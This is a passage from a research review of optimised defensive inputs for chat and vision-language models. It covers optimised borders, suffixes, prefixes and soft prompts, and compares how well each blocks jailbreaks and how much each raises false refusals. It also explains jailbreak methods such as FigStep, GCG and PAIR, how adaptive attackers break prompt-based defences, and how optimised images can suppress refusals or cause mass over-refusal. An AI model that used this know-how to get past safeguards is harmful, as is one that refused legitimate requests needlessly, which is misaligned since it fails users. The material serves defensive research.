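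A suitable test would use pairs of requests with the same picture, such as the knife with a question about sharpening it and the knife with a question about hurting someone. A defence that recognised harmful intent would refuse only the second request, while one that reacted to the knife would refuse both.

### Adding the border only when a reply looks unsafe

An operator can limit the damage to ordinary requests by using the border only on suspicious ones. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ECSO, a defence from Gou and colleagues (2024). ECSO prompts the model to check whether its first answer is safe. If the check marks the answer as unsafe, ECSO replaces the picture with a written description and prompts the model again. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, classes ECSO as input pre-processing, together with UniGuard and AdaShield-S, although ECSO needs a first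 answer to determine whether to change the input.

The adaptive combination adds the border only if ECSO flags the first reply, and ECSO then checks the new reply. The static combination adds the border to every picture before ECSO starts. The results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Defence | FigStep resisted (%) | MME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 1798 |
| ECSO | 80.8 | 1821 |
| DAVSP | 84.2 | 1602 |
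| Adaptive combination | 86.8 | 1822 |
| Static combination | 94.2 | 1602 |

The adaptive combination kept the MME score at 1822, compared with 1602 for the static version, which put the border on every picture. Its rate of resisting attacks was 7.4 percentage points lower than the static version's, presumably because the border can't help when ECSO fails to flag a harmful reply. It was still slightly better than DAVSP alone on both measures. Zhang and colleagues describe the static version's resistance rate as nearly 100%, but it was 94.2%. The undefended MME score is 20 points lower than in their main comparison, which the paper doesn't explain, but the 220-point difference between the adaptive and static versions is far larger.

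ECSO's contribution may depend heavily on the attack. It raised resistance to FigStep by almost 38 points here, but in Hao and colleagues' test on the same model, it reduced harmful replies on MM-SafetyBench only from 78.3% to 73.5%. A combination that relies on ECSO to flag requests could be much weaker against attacks like those in MM-SafetyBench.

The selective approach also takes longer. In Zhang and colleagues' DAVSP, the defender only has to modify the input, which adds almost no delay. ECSO has the model write a reply, assess it, and sometimes describe the picture and answer again. Hao and colleagues found that response time rose from 1.8 to 4.1 seconds for harmless requests and from about 9.5 to 19 seconds for harmful ones.

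The result is less reassuring about over-refusal than the MME score suggests. There is rarely a reason for ECSO to flag an answer about the contents of an ordinary photograph, so the model answers most MME questions without the border. Among harmless requests, borderline ones are the most likely to be flagged. They would then receive both the border and the safety prompt, so users who make them could see little of the benefit.

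## Can optimised text do the same job?

Optimised text can make a model refuse far more jailbreaks, but there is much less evidence that it can also reduce false refusals. Text would be a convenient substitute for a picture because it's short and every chat model accepts it. Two defences from 2024, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), add 20 and 15 tokens to a request, while a picture can add from 66 to nearly 3,000. Both defences mainly aim to stop jailbreaks, and for harmless requests they aim only to keep the model's behaviour unchanged.

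### Why tokens are harder to optimise than pixels

An optimiser can't change a word in tiny steps, as it can the brightness of a pixel. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (32,000 for Llama 2), each with its own vector, and the points between two of those vectors don't correspond to any token. The optimiser therefore has to jump from one text to another, and a text of 15 tokens has more than 10⁶⁷ possible versions.

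The gradient can still help choose which replacement tokens to try. RPO and PAT both use a search taken from the GCG attack. This search represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if a little of that 1 moved to a different token. But replacing a token moves all of it at once, and an estimate for a tiny change can be badly wrong for a large one. The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. It then measures the true loss for a random sample of them and keeps the best.

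Suppose the gradient predicts that one replacement will lower the loss by 0.8 and another by 0.5. When the optimiser tests both, the first raises the loss by 0.1 and the second lowers it by 0.3, so it keeps the second, which it could not have identified from the gradient alone.

Testing candidate texts takes a lot of compute. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) test 512 candidates at each update of their defence, each on 25 harmful and 25 ordinary requests, so changing one token takes about 25,600 runs of the model. An update of the Magic Image changes every pixel after running the model forwards and backwards on two requests.

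### RPO: optimising against the worst attack

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, optimise a suffix against attacks that change during the optimisation. Let d be the defensive text, x a harmful request, and A(x) the set of jailbroken versions of x that an attacker could send. For any version x̃, there are two losses:

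L_adv(x̃, d) = −log P(harmful reply | x̃, d)

L_safe(x̃, d) = −log P(refusal | x̃, d)

The attacker chooses the version with the lowest L_adv. The defender then chooses the text that gives the lowest L_safe against that version:

minimise over d: L_safe(x\*, d), where x\* is the x̃ in A(x) that minimises L_adv(x̃, d)

Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, although it contains two minimisations. The name fits if the model can only refuse or give the harmful reply. The version that makes the harmful reply most likely then also makes a refusal least likely, so it maximises L_safe. The objective becomes

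min over d, max over x̃ in A(x): L_safe(x̃, d)

The algorithm alternates between the two sides.

1. Add the current suffix to 25 harmful instructions.
2. Every 50 steps, generate new jailbreaks with that suffix in place, and give each instruction the one with the lowest L_adv. The candidates come from GCG, from PAIR (in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works) and from a collection of handwritten jailbreaks.
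3. At every step, use the token search to find a replacement in the suffix that lowers L_safe, added up over all the instructions.

Over 500 steps, the attacks change about ten times. Without these changes, the suffix might only work against the particular strings it started with.

Zhou and colleagues also present a proof that the suffix should help against attacks they did not use in the optimisation. In the printed formula, the guaranteed benefit grows with the chance that the new attack is stronger than the old ones. In their explanation, it shrinks as that chance grows, so the formula probably has a sign error. The proof doesn't cover harmless requests.

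The suffix was optimised on Llama-2-7B and tested on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B had little room to improve, since the PAIR attack succeeded on only four requests without the suffix. With the suffix, it succeeded on none. PAIR's success rate fell further on other models, from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4. The success rate of another attack, GCG, fell to zero on all six models tested.

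Handwritten jailbreaks were harder to stop. On Vicuna-13B, they succeeded 79% of the time without the suffix and 70% with it, even though the optimisation had included jailbreaks of this kind. The rate fell to 15% when a language model rephrased each request first. The suffix also helped less on HarmBench, which covers more kinds of harm and includes four attacks that Zhou and colleagues had not used in the optimisation. There, the suffix cut the average success rate of six attacks from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna-13B and from 9.7% to 3.2% on Llama-2-7B.

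Zhou and colleagues measured how the suffix affects general ability on harmless tasks. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers in short conversations out of ten, fell from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna-13B and from 6.18 to 6.05 on Llama-2-7B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. They also report that the suffix does not cause unnecessary refusals, but the main text gives no refusal rate to support this.

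They suggest that the suffix has little effect on requests a model would readily answer because it only strengthens an existing tendency to refuse. With borderline requests, that tendency is already the problem, so if they are right, the suffix could make the model refuse the Python question more often.

As a side effect, the model sometimes mentioned the suffix in its answer, mostly when the user's request was short. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest adding the suffix only to longer requests, since strong attacks also tend to be long. Many borderline requests are short, so under this rule the suffix would not cause extra refusals of them, but it also would not correct the refusals the model already makes.

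### PAT: adding ordinary requests to the loss

PAT puts its optimised text before the request and adds harmless examples to the objective. Let d be the defensive prefix, a an attack string, x a harmful request and q an ordinary question. Mo and colleagues alternate between two updates:

attack: choose a to minimise −log P(harmful reply | d, x, a)

defence: choose d to minimise α × [−log P(good answer | d, q)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(refusal | d, x, a)]

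The first term, multiplied by α, protects ordinary answers. If a prefix makes the model refuse everything, the second term becomes small but the first becomes large. As expected, Mo and colleagues found that a smaller α stopped more attacks but reduced general ability.

This looks just like the Magic Image's two-part loss, with α in place of λ₂, but the data differ in an important way. Xia and colleagues used borderline requests that the model wrongly refused, while Mo and colleagues used 100 ordinary questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing searches. A chat model already answers nearly all such questions.

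As in the one-pixel example, requests that the model already handles well barely affect the gradient. Assuming the same sensitivity, a weather question that the model refuses 1% of the time contributes about 1/55 as much to the gradient as a borderline request that it refuses 55% of the time. The model wrongly refuses almost no ordinary questions to begin with, so PAT's first term does little about refusals until the prefix starts to cause them. The term can then prevent new false refusals on those questions.

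PAT's target refusals also avoid the unfamiliar style that can be a problem for the Magic Image. Mo and colleagues got the refusals from the model they were optimising on, by giving it the plain harmful requests, so the wording was already natural for that model.

They optimised one prefix for Vicuna-7B and another for Llama-2-7B. The table gives average success rates for five attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the scores for general ability.

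| Model | Attacks that succeeded (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, no defence | 70.8 | 6.55 | 51.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, PAT | 1.8 | 6.68 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, no defence | 32.6 | 6.75 | 50.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, PAT | 0.8 | 6.78 | 50.2 |

Zhou and colleagues note that PAT optimises only against GCG-style attack strings, and suggest that this could make it less effective against other attacks. On Vicuna-7B, PAT still cut the success rates of two other attacks. PAIR's fell from 79% to 1%, and that of AutoDAN, which writes more readable attack text, fell from 72% to 5%.

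The way Mo and colleagues count successes probably makes every defence in their comparison look more effective than it is. For PAIR and a similar attack, GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. For the other three attacks, they searched the replies for refusal phrases, and their list includes "Hello" and "It seems". A harmful answer that began with a greeting would count as a refusal.

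It is also unclear how much optimisation improves on a good handwritten prompt. On Llama-2-7B, a handwritten prompt called Self-Reminder cut the average attack success rate to 1.4%, close to PAT's 0.8%. On Vicuna-7B, the reported rates with Self-Reminder are the same as with no defence for all five attacks. Such an exact match is unlikely, so the comparison may contain an error.

The MT-Bench scores rose by 0.03 and 0.13 with PAT. Mo and colleagues attribute this to better coding and reasoning, but differences this small could easily be noise. When a prefix optimised on two Vicuna models was used on other models, GPT-3.5's MMLU score fell from 64.6 to 60.8 and GPT-4's MT-Bench score fell from 9.32 to 8.77. The main text doesn't report how often models refused harmless requests.

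### When the harmful request is in the picture

PAT is much less effective when the harmful content is in an image. Zhang and colleagues tested it alongside DAVSP, the optimised border. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, PAT raised the share of FigStep attacks that the model resisted from 43.0% to 50.2%, a far smaller gain than the border's. On Qwen2-VL-7B, PAT raised the share from 73.6% to 90.2%, but the handwritten AdaShield-S prompt did better.

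That handwritten prompt also beat PAT on all three parts of MM-SafetyBench, on both models. The gap was large when the harmful words appeared as text in the image. LLaVA resisted 94.4% of those attacks with the handwritten prompt and 77.4% with PAT. PAT also reduced general ability more on Qwen2-VL, lowering the MM-Vet score by 6.8 points, compared with 1.8 for AdaShield-S.

The test puts PAT at a disadvantage. PAT is optimised on harmful text followed by an attack string, whereas in FigStep only the picture is harmful. AdaShield's developers wrote their prompt for such pictures. Zhang and colleagues also don't say in the main text whether they optimised a new prefix for each model. If they reused one from a text-only model, some of the weakness could come from the transfer. The result still shows that a text defence can fail to cover images, and that optimised text isn't necessarily better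 than a few well-chosen sentences.

### Soft prompts: removing the vocabulary

A soft prompt avoids the token search. The defender feeds the model a few extra vectors directly, rather than taking them from the table of word vectors. Their numbers can take any value, so ordinary gradient steps work on them as they do on pixels.

A picture also reaches the language model as vectors, but only ones that the encoder can produce from pixels. A soft prompt can use any vectors, but adding one requires access to the model's embedding layer, where words become vectors. Users normally can't send vectors to a hosted model, so only its developers could add a soft prompt.

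Safety-Activation Prompt Tuning (SAPT) is a recent example for vision-language models. Tang, Xin and colleagues presented it in *SafetyReminder* at the AAAI conference in 2026. They noticed that a jailbroken model often gives a harmful answer and then warns at the end that the activity is illegal. They insert a soft prompt into the reply while the model is still writing, to try to trigger that reaction earlier.

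The training data are balanced, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples. Each consists of a picture, a request and the beginning of a reply, followed by the soft prompt p. The generation loss has a part for each kind of request:

L_gen = −log P(refusal | harmful request, start of a harmful reply, p) − log P(rest of the answer | harmless request, start of a good answer, p)

The model should break off a harmful reply and refuse, but carry on with a good answer as if nothing had happened. A second loss works on the activations. Tang and colleagues first train a classifier f to tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's activation h at the last input token. They then freeze it and penalise the soft prompt when the classifier gets an example wrong:

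L_cls = −[c log f(h) + (1 − c) log(1 − f(h))]

Here c is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The full loss is L = L_gen + 0.05 × L_cls, and the optimiser changes only four vectors.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the generation loss reduced attack success much more than the classification loss. With no defence, attacks from four sources succeeded 78.4% of the time on average. The classification loss alone reduced this only to 74.7%, the generation loss alone to 19.7%, and both together to 6.2%. Tang and colleagues suggest that, without the generation loss, the soft prompt can satisfy the classifier without making the model refuse.

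SAPT's soft prompt doesn't accompany every request, so it is not quite a universal input. After every 16 tokens of a reply, the system temporarily adds the soft prompt and checks the classifier's score. If the score is above 0.8, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it and the reply continues unchanged. An operator therefore needs to be able to read the model's activations and interrupt its writing, as well as insert vectors.

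Over three benchmarks and three kinds of optimised attack, the average success rate fell from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL-7B. Refusals of the 218 harmless questions in MM-Vet rose slightly, from 2.3% to 3.7% on LLaVA (three more refusals) and from 3.7% to 4.1% on Qwen2-VL (one more).

One would expect a small rise from this design, because SAPT can add refusals but has no obvious way to remove them. If the classifier flags a problem, the soft prompt pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise the model's reply is unchanged, even if it is a mistaken refusal.

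### A soft prompt on every request

*The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, comes closer to testing a universal soft prompt. It is evidently the preprint, since it has the same six authors, almost the same title and the same method, apart from details such as training the classifier together with the soft prompt. It also compares the method with plain prompt tuning, which places a soft prompt before every request. Tang and colleagues trained that soft prompt on their own data so that the model would refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally.

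The table gives percentages. The benchmarks are FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe, and the adversarial images carry noise that an attacker has optimised.

| Model and defence | Attacks succeeding: benchmarks | Attacks succeeding: adversarial images | MM-Vet questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 76.1 | 94.2 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain soft prompt | 3.9 | 61.8 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SAPT | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
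| MiniGPT-v2-7B, none | 18.2 | 91.7 | 11.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B, plain soft prompt | 0.2 | 22.3 | 19.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B, SAPT | 0.3 | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 19.9 | 95.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, plain soft prompt | 0.2 | 52.9 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, SAPT | 0.7 | 7.9 | 4.6 |

The plain soft prompt stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmarks, but it increased false refusals on every model. On Qwen2-VL, it raised them from 3 of the 218 questions to 38, and the MM-Vet score fell from 59.0 to 31.3. The extra refusals can explain at most 16 points of that drop, even if every refused question would otherwise have earned full marks. So the soft prompt must also have made many of the remaining answers worse. Tang and colleagues think it overfitted to the small training set.

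Harmless examples in the training data therefore help reduce false refusals but don't guarantee that they will be rare. When Tang and colleagues removed the harmless part of SAPT's loss on LLaVA, FigStep and adversarial-image attacks stopped working entirely, but the MM-Vet score fell to 28.7. With the harmless part, the score was 31.0, almost the same as the undefended model's 31.4.

The preprint's accuracy figures imply that SAPT's detector wrongly flagged about 55 of 400 harmless prompts on LLaVA and about 39 on Qwen2-VL, in a test that also included 400 harmful prompts. Refusals on MM-Vet rose by far less than these false-alarm rates. Either the soft prompt often lets the model continue after a false alarm, which the loss rewards, or MM-Vet questions rarely trigger the detector. Testing borderline requests would distinguish between these explanations, but neither version of the paper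 includes such a test. In the preprint, Tang and colleagues list a higher rate of refusing normal requests as a limitation.

### Fewer false refusals, or just no more than before?

The table compares the main types of optimised input. Making any of them requires white-box access to at least one model, so the access column lists only the access needed to use the finished input.

| Method | What is optimised | Access needed to use it | Can people read it? | Effect on false refusals |
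|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Image | Pixels of a separate picture | Image input | No | Fell on borderline requests on all seven models |
| DAVSP | Pixels of a border | Image input | No | No test on borderline requests |
| RPO | 20 tokens after the request | Text input | Real tokens, but no clear meaning | Zhou and colleagues report no increase, without a rate |
| PAT | 15 tokens before the request | Text input | Real tokens, but gibberish | No rate reported |
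| Plain soft prompt | Vectors before the request | Embedding layer | No, it contains no words | Rose on ordinary questions on all three models |
| SAPT | Four vectors inserted into the reply | Embedding layer, activations and control of the writing | No, it contains no words | Rose slightly on ordinary questions on every model |

Of these methods, only the Magic Image has reduced false refusals in published results. SAPT added a few. RPO and PAT at best added none, but their tests of general ability can't confirm this for borderline requests.

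Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), an older soft prompt from Zheng and colleagues (2024), had mixed results. It moves a request's representation inside the model towards refusal if the request is harmful and away from refusal if it is harmless, so it aims to reduce both errors. When Tang and colleagues tested it for their conference paper, refusals of MM-Vet questions fell from 3.7% to 1.4% on Qwen2-VL but rose from 2.3% to 2.8% on LLaVA. The fall on Qwen2-VL is only five questions. Even if all five changed from a refusal to an answer and none changed the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 16 tests. With DRO, attacks still succeeded at average rates of 62.0% on LLaVA and 43.0% on Qwen2-VL.

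Text may still be able to correct both errors, since the obstacle is more likely the choice of examples than text itself. PAT's loss already has the right form, so someone could replace the Bing questions with borderline requests that the model refuses, then test the new prefix on XSTest and OKTest. Satisfying both terms of the loss at once might be harder for a token search than for a pixel optimiser, because the search has only 15 positions to work with. Comparing the prefix with a soft prompt optimised on the same examples would show how much of any shortfall came from limiting the prefix to tokens in the vocabulary.

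More recent work does aim to reduce both errors without changing the model's weights. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its candidates for the next word. Their method, Adaptive Contrastive Decoding, compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without a system prompt that demands extreme safety, and uses the difference to adjust the probabilities of refusal words. On average over five datasets, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. Because the method uses the system prompt only for comparison and makes the correction as the model chooses each word, an operator would need access to the next-word probabilities, which a prefix or a picture doesn't require.

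## Does the effect carry over to other models and survive attackers who adapt?

An operator who lacks a model's weights can only use an input optimised on another model, which works only if the effect carries over. In the best-controlled test of an optimised picture, little of the effect carried over. Attackers who adapt to a defence are an even harder test, and prompt-based defences have done badly against them.

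### Three kinds of generalisation

A test can depart from the conditions of the optimisation in three ways:

- It can use new requests of the same general kind.
- It can use new kinds of attack, which disguise harmful requests in ways that the training data did not include.
- It can use another model.

The last is the most demanding in principle, because the loss contains nothing about any other model.

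| Defence | New requests | New kinds of attack | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Image | Held-out prompts and two other collections | GCG strings and held-out kinds of handwritten jailbreak | Each model had its own image |
| ESIII | All of them, since its optimisation used no user requests | Harmful text prompts and optimised attack images | Three models, with images exchanged between them |
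| DAVSP | Held-out requests from MM-SafetyBench | FigStep and optimised attack images | Three open models, and some examples from GPT-4o |
| RPO | JailbreakBench and HarmBench | Four attacks left out of its optimisation | Several, including GPT-4 |

PAT's developers also tried a prefix from two Vicuna models on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

ESIII did well against new kinds of attack. Hao and colleagues found that on LLaVA-1.5-13B it cut the rate of harmful replies to 520 text prompts from 40.2% to 2.6%. With images optimised to jailbreak the model, the rate fell from 62.0% to 1.4%. They point out that laying one image over another can itself disrupt an optimised attack image, so some of the second reduction may not come from the safety instructions.

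### DAVSP on models it was not optimised for

DAVSP, the optimised border, has the most informative transfer test because it includes a control. Zhang and colleagues optimised the border on LLaVA-1.5-13B and used it unchanged on three other models, together with the usual handwritten safety prompt. As a control, they tested the prompt alone. The table gives the percentage of FigStep attacks resisted, with the original model in the first row.

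| Model | No defence | Prompt alone | Prompt and border |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (original) | 43.0 | 44.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.6 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 58.0 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Most of the protection on the three new models came from the text prompt. The border added 40 points on its original model and between 0.6 and 3 points elsewhere.

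Two of those gains could only be small, because the prompt had left almost nothing to improve. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, only three of the 500 attacks still succeeded with the prompt alone. The border stopped all three, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four.

DeepSeek-VL is the better test. With the prompt alone, 163 attacks succeeded, and adding the transferred border reduced that to 148, a 9% reduction. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the same border stopped 72% of the attacks that got past the prompt. Even the drop of 15 on DeepSeek-VL could be partly chance, since the published totals don't show how many attacks stopped working and how many started working when the border was added.

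Qwen2-VL was tested with both a borrowed border and one made for it. With the prompt alone, 16 attacks succeeded, compared with ten with the borrowed border and four with the model's own. On the part of MM-SafetyBench that combines generated pictures with lettering, the model resisted 96.4% of attacks with the prompt alone, 96.9% with the borrowed border and 99.1% with its own. The borrowed border achieved half of the gain from the model's own border on the first test and about a sixth on the second. Over all nine comparisons on MM-SafetyBench, adding the borrowed border changed resistance by between −0.5 and +0.9 percentage points.

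The control also left the user's picture at full size. Shrinking it could make the lettering in a FigStep image harder to read, so some of these gains may not come from the optimised pixels. The transfer test contains no harmless requests, and a prompt that takes LLaVA-1.5-7B from 44.8% to 99.4% may well make it refuse more of those too.

The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker. Zhang and colleagues describe a case study in which the border from LLaVA-1.5-13B helped GPT-4o resist harmful requests. Individual cases show that this can happen but not how often, and GPT-4o might have refused many such requests anyway.

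Hao and colleagues are more optimistic about ESIII. They tested pictures optimised for each of their three models on the others, and report that the defence stayed effective and the models still accepted harmless requests. The transfer test did not include a control using only ESIII's written instructions. In a separate test of those instructions alone, models still gave harmful replies to between 66% and 83% of requests, so the instructions are unlikely to explain a strong result. An unoptimised overlay might explain more of the result, because it would also obscure part of the user's picture.

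### What attack images suggest about transfer

More researchers have studied transfer for attacks than for defences, and the optimisation problem is nearly the same for both. The largest early study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), covered more than 40 open models. An optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

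Images transferred partially between four almost identical models, which started from the same weights and had overlapping training data. An image made for one of them raised a score for harmful and useful replies on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that one possible reason is the number of possible images. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has almost two million digits, while the number of possible 20-token texts has roughly 100. This gives the optimiser enough freedom to find an image that exploits peculiarities of one model. The same reasoning would apply to a defensive image. It would also fit RPO's better transfer between models, since a 20-token suffix optimised on Llama-2-7B still helped on GPT-4, but that is one comparison between very different methods.

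In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since reported that a single image made using one open model worked on several others, though less often on commercial ones. Operators can therefore no longer rely on poor transfer for protection.

In the 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues also optimised an image for a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes through the data, the score had fallen from 87.5% to about 40%, not far above the 30% the model reached without an optimised image. If defensive images weaken in the same way, a model could need a new one even after further training on the same data.

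### Do the limits bind both sides equally?

Whether poor transfer hurts the defender or the attacker more depends on who has the weights.

Poor transfer between models favours the defender when a developer hosts a closed model. The developer can optimise a defence directly on that model. Outside attackers lack the weights, so they need either an attack that transfers from another model or a way to improve one by trial and error.

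A company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model is in a worse position. Like its attackers, it has no access to the model's gradients, so it has to use a defensive input optimised on another model. Poor transfer between models therefore limits both the company and its attackers.

With an open model, the attacker can optimise an attack on the exact weights. Someone running the model on their own computer can also leave out the defensive picture, so an optimised input can protect a model only when the operator controls what reaches it.

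Defenders also need a higher success rate than attackers do. Suppose an input optimised on another model has the intended effect on one request in ten. It would be useless as a defence, because nine in ten harmful requests would be unaffected, but an attacker who can try again with different requests or images may find that rate sufficient. A modest improvement in transfer therefore helps attackers sooner than it helps defenders.

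### What an adaptive test must allow

All the transfer results above come from requests and images that existed before the defence did, or that nobody had shaped around it. They measure an average. If δ is the defensive input and x a harmful request, they estimate

average over a fixed set of x: P(harmful reply | x, δ)

An adaptive attacker chooses x after learning about δ, so the relevant quantity is closer to

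maximum over every x the attacker can find: P(harmful reply | x, δ)

An attacker who learns nothing from failure can still have a high chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts, even when a single attempt almost never works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a convincing test requires. The attacker must know how the defence works and be free to redesign the attack around it. The attacker should also have ample computing power, because the aim is to learn whether the defence works, and a few days of computing time is a poor barrier. Researchers must state whether the attacker has the weights and gradients, sees the output probabilities, or sees only the finished reply. They should include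 human attackers, who often succeed where automated searches fail. Someone should also read the successful replies to check that the attack defeated the defence and not just the scoring.

Many defence papers test only against a list of old jailbreaks or a standard attack that hasn't been adapted to the defence. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) examines defences against instructions hidden in the material a model reads, and finds that several were published without any adaptive test. It asks researchers to make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt known attacks to their own defence.

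Results can change completely when attackers adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues broke three prompt-based defences with attack success rates above 95%. One of the three was RPO, even though it had been trained against worst-case attacks.

If an input is meant to correct both kinds of refusal error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, the test should also include borderline requests, because otherwise a defence could pass by refusing everything. An attacker who knows that a picture makes the model more willing to answer alarming but harmless questions might try to disguise a harmful request as one. A test limited to familiar jailbreaks would miss this weakness.

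### Did DAVSP face an adaptive attacker?

Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can only send requests and read replies, but they also ran one stress test with white-box access. They took 100 requests from MM-SafetyBench and used gradients to make attack images for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The model resisted 93% of the attacks with the optimised border and 81% with a border of random pixels.

The random border is a good control because both versions shrink the attacker's picture and surround it. With 100 requests, chance alone would produce a 12-point gap only once or twice in a hundred such tests, so the optimised pixels probably help.

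Zhang and colleagues report using white-box access but don't say whether they made the attack images with the border in place. If they did, the attacker had adapted to the border, and 93% would be an impressive result. If they made the images on the bare model, the defence shrank and surrounded images tuned for other conditions, which could have weakened them by accident.

The strength of the attack is also unclear. With the handwritten prompt and no attack images, the same model resisted between 82% and 94% of requests in the three parts of MM-SafetyBench. The 81% rate with a random border is just below that range, so the attack images may have lowered resistance very little. Resistance rates for the same 100 requests without the attack would settle this.

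Hao and colleagues' test of ESIII has a similar gap. They describe attack images that the overlay disrupted, but they don't describe an attacker who took the overlay into account. A stronger test of either defence would give the attacker the finished defensive input and the accompanying text, and run the attack with both in place.

### Would secrecy or regular replacement help?

An operator could hide the optimised input or change it often. What follows is reasoning, not the result of a test.

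Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows a system's design but not its secret key. A defensive picture could serve as the key if its pixels were kept secret, even if the method were public. An attacker would then lack the exact input needed to compute gradients through the defended system. They could still use trial and error, which needs only the model's replies, although limiting the number of requests could slow them down.

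A picture is also a weaker secret than a cryptographic key. A nearly correct guess at a good key is useless, but an attacker with the model's weights could optimise a substitute picture on similar data and develop attacks against that. How much secrecy helps depends on whether those attacks also work against the original. The model refused at similar rates with each of the five Magic Images that Xia and colleagues made for it, but the jailbreaks that succeeded may have differed from one image to another. A researcher could check whether they did, then optimise an attack against one image and try it on the other four.

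Some inputs would be hard to keep secret. A model asked to describe a picture protected by ESIII might reveal ESIII's list of safety instructions, and models sometimes mentioned RPO's suffix in their answers. The pixels of a Magic Image should be harder to recover this way, since a description in words leaves out most of them.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden instructions, argues that defences tend to last when they rely on something the attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where a piece of content came from. A secret picture would meet that standard only if attackers could learn little about it from substitutes.

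Replacing the picture regularly would add protection if attacks on one picture failed on the next. An attack that takes three days to develop would then be of little use against a picture that changes every day. The developer would have an advantage because it can optimise directly on the model's weights, while an outsider has to start again using only the model's replies. Each new picture would still need testing for both refusal errors, so replacement would take more work than the optimisation alone.

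Choosing a picture at random for every request would give limited protection, because an attacker can resend the request and will usually get a different picture. If an attack works against 20% of the pictures in a large pool, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Keeping the same picture for each user over a fixed period would remove those extra chances, as long as the attacker couldn't open more accounts.

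## How can the same technique serve attackers?

An optimiser pushes a model towards whichever target replies it is given, and its objective does not distinguish safe targets from harmful ones. An image optimised to make the model refuse every request will make it less useful, while one optimised to make it answer harmful requests will make it more dangerous.

Optimising an image for a harmless purpose can also make a model easier to jailbreak. When Xia and colleagues optimised an image only for useful answers to borderline requests, Qwen2-VL also refused fewer jailbreaks. They cite earlier research on optimising images to jailbreak models, but their limitations section discusses only cases where the Magic Image works poorly, not misuse.

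Other ways of adjusting a model without retraining it can also make it refuse more or less often. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes interventions that act on a model while it runs. One kind raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, while versions built as controls sharply reduced refusals and let more attacks succeed.

### Suppressing refusals

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) that a single optimised image can suppress refusals on several open models.

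How much this helps an attacker depends on their access to the model. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer hardly needs such an image, because they can retrain the model or remove its refusal direction. The image is more useful against a company that offers the same open model through a website, because the attacker can only send the website text and pictures but can still optimise the image on the public weights. Against a closed model, the attacker has to rely on transfer, which is much less dependable.

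### Causing false refusals

The opposite attack makes a model refuse harmless requests, which denies service to legitimate users. In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that adds faint noise to ordinary pictures and posts them online. People who ask a rival's model about one of these pictures get a refusal and may conclude that the rival's product is worse.

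In tests on four open models, the models refused harmless questions about the altered picture 88% to 93% of the time on average, depending on how much the attacker knew about the question in advance. The rates were nearly as high for unrelated questions, which a user might ask while the picture is still part of the conversation. Each picture had its own noise, so the noise isn't strictly universal, but the same altered picture caused refusals for many different questions.

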